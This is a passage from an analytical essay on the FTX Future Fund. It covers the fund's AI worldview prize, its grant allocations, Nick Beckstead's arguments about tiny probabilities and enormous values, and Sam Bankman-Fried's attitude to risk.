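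The prize also excluded some of the most important questions. A commenter listed arguments that would not qualify: that nobody can do much about AI risk, that another risk is more pressing, that longtermism is false, and that the future may be bad and so not worth protecting. Beckstead had treated the last of these as an open question in his dissertation. He answered criticism of the prize's design by saying that the fund wanted to begin with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly. But a funder also needs to know how much its money can reduce a risk, and the prize covered only the size of the risk.

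The contest never reached its deadline. Beckstead's forum page shows entries posted as late as 5 November 2022, six days before the team announced its resignation. Writing in a personal capacity, he added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid and that he was very sad about the disruption to contestants.

Open Philanthropy said within two weeks that it would hold a similar contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 across six prizes, less than half of the $500,000 the Future Fund would have paid for a single prize. The contest kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and loss of control, and accepted work published since the original prize opened so that people who had already started could still enter.

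### What the odds imply

The following calculation is a reconstruction from figures in the dissertation and the prize, and Beckstead did not publish it. A 20% chance of AGI by 2043, times a 15% chance that it leads to catastrophe, is a 3% chance of catastrophe. Beckstead's 15% covers AGI at any time up to 2070, but is applied here to the earlier date. If a programme of grants cut the risk by one part in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 30 in a million. On the 2013 estimate of 10 billion expected years, humanity would gain 300,000 expected years.

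Reducing the AI risk by a thousandth would do 30 times as much good as eliminating this century's one-in-a-million risk of a 10-kilometre asteroid strike, even if such a strike were certain to cause extinction. This is the main reason someone with Beckstead's estimates of the risks would move from asteroids to AI without changing the philosophy.

Changing the odds does not easily overturn the result. At the lower $500,000 thresholds, 10% and 7%, the gain would be 70,000 years. Even if sceptics had won both $1.5 million prizes by bringing each probability down to 3%, the gain would still be about 9,000 years, close to the 10,000 that the dissertation had treated as overwhelmingly important. AI would then look less urgent than engineered pandemics, if Ord's figure for those is about right, but it would still look important. One commenter, "howdoyousay?", similarly doubted that any likely change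 in the odds would lead the fund to stop paying for good solutions.

The weakest number is the assumed one-thousandth cut in risk, which neither the dissertation nor the prize announcement gives any way to estimate. If the grants cut the risk by only a millionth, the gain is 300 years, and if they accidentally speed up dangerous AI research, the gain becomes a loss. The figure of 10 billion years is also disputable, for the reasons Thorstad and others have given.

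### Where the money went

By the end of June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. AI had received the most grants but came third by value.

| Area | Grants | Total | Regrants | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M | $7M | $3M | $24M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M | $1M | $12M | $18M |
| AI | 76 | $20M | $11M | $5M | $5M |
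| Other | 17 | $16M | under $1M | $1M | $15M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M | $3M | $2M | $5M |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8M | $4M | $3M | none |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7M | $5M | under $1M | $2M |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3M | $1M | under $1M | $2M |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2M | under $1M | $1M | none |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | $1M | under $1M | under $1M | $1M |
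| Space governance | 7 | under $1M | under $1M | under $1M | none |
| All areas | 262 | $132M | $31M | $27M | $73M |

AI and biorisk together received $50 million, or 38% of the money. The four clearly broad areas (growth, exceptional people, epistemic institutions, and values) received $28 million, or 21%. This is consistent with Beckstead's earlier statement that the fund was more interested in existential risks. But the largest area was the effective altruism movement, which he had also supported at Open Philanthropy.

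AI's share of the money varied widely with who chose the grants. It received about 35% of the money that regrantors directed, 19% of the open call and only 7% of the staff-led grants. This may reflect the projects available to fund more than how much each group cared about AI. AI grants averaged about $260,000 and biorisk grants $1 million, and regrantors mostly made small grants. The staff's 7% was a single grant of about $5 million. The team had also expected other funders to support most of the best staff-led projects anyway, so these grants are a poor guide to what it thought most important.

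Another difficulty is that the fund gave each grant only one label, so a project to draw talented students into AI safety might appear under effective altruism or exceptional people. The amount for AI-related work was therefore probably more than $20 million. Nearly all of the "Other" category was one staff-led grant of about $15 million, probably the one to Longview Philanthropy, which was to distribute it among nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research and other areas.

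These figures stop more than four months before the fund closed, and before it announced the AI prize. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* page gives a lifetime total of around $100 million, less than the fund had already given by June. That page relies on the fund's public grant lists, so it probably omits grants that were never made public.

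## Small chances of very large gains, and the fund's attitude to risk

The case for the far future gives full weight to a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity lasts for trillions of years. In chapter six of his dissertation, Beckstead concluded that no moral theory can deal plausibly with tiny chances of enormous gains.

### The devil at your deathbed

In one thought experiment, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years, then that one for a ticket for 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

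| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | about 1 in 22,000 |

(The dissertation prints 0.9999, which would leave a 37% chance after 10,000 steps. Beckstead must have meant 0.999, because he gives the final chance as about one in 20,000.)

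Each swap looks like a good trade and raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. But someone who accepts all 10,000 swaps will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead later turned the chapter into a paper with Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, who made most of the revisions and added most of the new ideas. A working paper (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) came out more than a year before Beckstead joined the FTX Foundation. In the published version, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), the devil makes 50,000 swaps, leaving less than one chance in a billion trillion.

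There are three ways to respond. A timid person refuses at least one swap, and so holds that no prize, however large, could make up for some tiny loss of probability. A reckless person accepts every swap, and would give up any sure good for a minute chance of something sufficiently better. A third person has intransitive preferences, holding that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Beckstead found this third response unsatisfying, though he thought the paradox was a fair reason to take it more seriously.

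Beckstead's own assumptions lead to recklessness. Period Independence sets no limit on how good a history can be, so for any sure good there is some possible future more than 22,000 times as valuable. Under Risk Neutrality, a 1 in 22,000 chance of that future is worth more than the sure good.

### What timidity costs

The natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the ceiling, and you must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person picks the first bet, because the extra happy years add almost no value and the extra second of misery still matters. That choice is hard to accept, and the problem doesn't depend on small probabilities, since heads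 has a one-in-two chance.

A floor on how bad things can get seems even worse. In the dissertation's example, someone near the floor would let 10⁸⁰ people instead of 10 trillion suffer for a year if a coin landed heads, so that one person could have two enjoyable days instead of one if it landed tails.

Beckstead and Thomas added an argument that doesn't depend on a ceiling. In their example, a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives, and a timid theory holds that a 9.9% chance of saving lives is never better than this, however many lives it would save. A modified machine saves ten times as many people, except that 1% of the time it partly fails and saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the number saved by ten if the machine works and reduces it by one if it fails. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves nobody when it fails,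 so the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people. If every change was an improvement, the timid theory is wrong, so a defender has to reject one of the changes, and it is hard to say which.

Another response is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But every outcome is very improbable if described in enough detail, so this rule could exclude everything. Beckstead and Thomas considered a better version, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even this version implies that creating one good life with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it.

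Timid theories also imply that some odd long shots are worth taking. Suppose a utopia's historians are almost certain that its past was wonderful. If they are right, the value of the world's history is already close to the theory's upper limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It might then be better to choose an action that helps a few people if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true than one that helps everyone alive if the historians are right.

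### How recklessness leads to fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Beckstead showed that a reckless person, who would give up a million happy years for some tiny chance of a much longer finite life, can hardly avoid fanaticism. Living happily forever is better than that longer life, so the same tiny chance of living forever is also better than the million years. The argument works for any finite number of years and any probability above zero.

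A merely reckless person can learn that a particular long shot is too unlikely to be worth the price. Evidence can't move a fanatic in this way unless it makes the infinite outcome strictly impossible. Beckstead imagined descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is out of reach. They could build a utopia, but fanatics would spend almost everything on looking for infinite value, and would go on doing so as their hopes shrank. (Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession", because other philosophers had started to use "fanaticism" for something close to recklessness.)

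Recklessness causes trouble even when every prize is finite. A reckless person can design a lottery with a half chance of one prize, a quarter chance of a much bigger one, an eighth chance of one bigger still, and so on. They would value playing this lottery more than any prize in it, so whatever they won, they would rather give it back and play again.

Being fairly sure that recklessness is wrong is also not enough to avoid it. Some philosophers think that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should weight each theory by how likely it is and maximise expected value across them. If even one of those theories sets no upper limit on value, the weighted total normally has no limit either, and the person has to act recklessly. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be an objection to handling moral uncertainty that way.

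### Using inconsistent principles "tastefully"

Beckstead wrote that he had "no solution to the paradox". He recommended that people keep using principles they know to be inconsistent, but use them "tastefully". For finite outcomes, he thought they should use his four assumptions and maximise expected value. He also thought they should generally assume that whatever is best for the far future gives the best chance of infinite value, because descendants who survive and flourish will be much better placed to pursue it. If that assumption fails, he thought they should be timid when weighing infinite prospects against finite ones.

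He defended this with examples from science. Mathematicians found contradictions in Georg Cantor's set theory between 1899 and 1903, and Ernst Zermelo didn't publish a replacement until 1908. In the meantime they kept using Cantor's theory, taking care not to derive nonsense from it. Beckstead compared moral theories to software, which is most likely to have bugs in extreme cases that its programmers never tested.

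This is a sensible way to treat infinities, but it does little to discourage long shots with finite payoffs. All the devil's tickets are for finite lives, so following the rule literally means accepting every swap. Beckstead said that fanaticism disturbed him very much, but that recklessness did not deeply disturb him. He also summarised his approach more loosely, as using each method where its implications are plausible. That would allow someone to turn down the last few thousand tickets, but it gives no guidance on where to stop.

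The gap matters because he acknowledged that trying to prevent extinction can look like choosing the devil's last ticket. In the earlier example, a grant programme cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 30 in a million. If humanity then has a one-in-10,000 chance of the very long future, the programme has a three-in-a-billion chance of securing it, far below one in 22,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo partly defends longtermists in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018). He argues that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream longtermist projects without also ruling out voting, wearing a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors. But he adds that it would be naive to put existential risk above everything else if the chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion.

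The case for reducing AI risk also doesn't depend entirely on the far future. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 30 in a million would save 240,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation. Someone who refuses the devil's later tickets could still think that worth funding, though it would no longer follow that the far future matters overwhelmingly more than anything else.

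### Grants that might fail

The fund's experiments with ways of giving money involved much more ordinary risks. In its launch announcement, it said that if bold experiments failed, it hoped to come away convinced that it should try something entirely different. If the decentralised methods failed, it would probably take more of the initiative itself. Even a timid person can reasonably try a method that may well fail in order to learn whether to expand it. A funder can also spread its bets. If 100 grants each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 38,000.

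The regranting trial began with 20 people in late February 2022 and had over 100 by early April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 60 others had no budgets but could recommend grants, and the team gave their recommendations some deference. The fund set aside over $100 million for the trial, and by mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth $31 million. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 each made up about three quarters of that amount.

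The team funded 69 of the roughly 1,700 applications to its open call, or 4%, for $27 million. It concluded that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected, though the return on money and staff time was still reasonable. Its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour of work, and it had no plans to repeat the call soon. Some forum users thought three weeks was too short for people outside effective altruism to hear about the call and develop an idea.

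The team guessed that regranting should probably continue in some form, and it planned a fuller review for October. At this early stage, it could learn something about staff time and about whether the fund was finding projects it would otherwise have missed, but little about whether the projects worked. It had committed $132 million and was still developing a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. One forum user suggested following up rejected applicants as well as successful ones, which would have made the tests more conclusive, but FTX collapsed in November.

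### Grants that might do harm

By Beckstead's arithmetic, a grant that accidentally raised the risk of extinction by one in a million would shorten humanity's expected future by 10,000 years. Longtermists therefore have more reason to worry about harmful grants than do funders whose worst likely outcome is wasted money.

Giving many people budgets increases this danger. Suppose each of 100 regrantors has an independent 1% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one will want to fund it is 63%. Partly for this reason, the fund kept the final decision. It also screened recommendations for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. But it usually decided within 72 hours, which left little time to work out whether, for example, an AI safety project might also speed up dangerous research. Regrantors' pay also depended partly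 on the volume of their grants, although quality counted too, and they could earn more if the fund later supported a project they had started.

The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. Some forum users defended this because a public list would let applicants with a bad project search for the one person willing to back it. Others worried that secrecy would favour people who already knew the regrantors.

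### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried's public comments about risk went well beyond funding experiments. In the 2022 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried, who accepted that label, said yes and that he felt "very strongly" about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing.

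Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical after checking that the second Earth would be somewhere humanity could not have settled anyway. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Ten rounds raise it by 22% but leave only a 0.12% chance that anything survives. Bankman-Fried's reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds. But because another round always raises the expected value, maximizing it would mean never stopping, which makes destruction certain.

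These bets are much worse than the devil's. The devil reduces your chance of winning by a thousandth and multiplies the prize by ten, whereas Cowen's game reduces your chance by almost half and only doubles the prize. Someone could refuse to play Cowen's game even once without being timid in Beckstead's sense. But Beckstead's rule for finite outcomes gives the same answer as Bankman-Fried if a second Earth doubles the value of the world. Both men also thought infinities cause serious trouble for expected value. They differed most clearly in their confidence, since Beckstead presented his approach as a stopgap for a paradox he could not solve.

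Bankman-Fried applied similar reasoning to money. He told 80,000 Hours that when he founded FTX, he had given it a 20% chance of any success, and that nobody else at the company was as optimistic. He thought a donor could find good uses for at least $100 billion, and so should aim for very large wins. Wiblin suggested that it was not so crazy for an altruist to bet $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, and Bankman-Fried agreed completely.

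Risk Neutrality doesn't imply this, because it concerns the value of outcomes, not sums of money. If the first $10 billion pays for better projects than the second, an even bet loses value on average. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that effective altruists needed new ways to spend all the money they were going to have, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns.

A US court later sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). A commentary in Fortune (2022) blamed his philosophy of decision-making for the company's fall. That is plausible, but his answer to a thought experiment doesn't show why he misused customers' money.

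Beckstead's argument only ranks outcomes and leaves other moral considerations aside, so it does not justify fraud by itself. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to the view that people should always choose the best prospect. Justifying fraud would require the further premise that a good enough expected outcome justifies any means. Utilitarians come closest to accepting that premise, but even they have to count the losses to customers and the damage to trust. Still, a reader who believes that the future is worth 100 million centuries will find little in the dissertation to explain why a promise should ever outweigh it.

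### Depending on one group of donors

Spreading money across 262 grants protects a funder if some of the grants fail, but not if its donors lose their money. The fund's four main donors were business associates, so their fortunes could fall together. 80,000 Hours had asked Bankman-Fried how likely he was to end up giving away less than $1 billion. He said that "something real bad would have to happen" and put the chance below 10%, though he wouldn't say it was below 1%. Even a risk of a few per cent matters to an organisation that has hired staff because it expects a grant.

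Beckstead and his colleagues resigned on 10 November 2022, saying that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. In the same statement, they questioned the integrity of the businesses that had funded their work and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. A week later, 80,000 Hours added a note to its interview, saying that it no longer endorsed the interview's portrayal of Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career.
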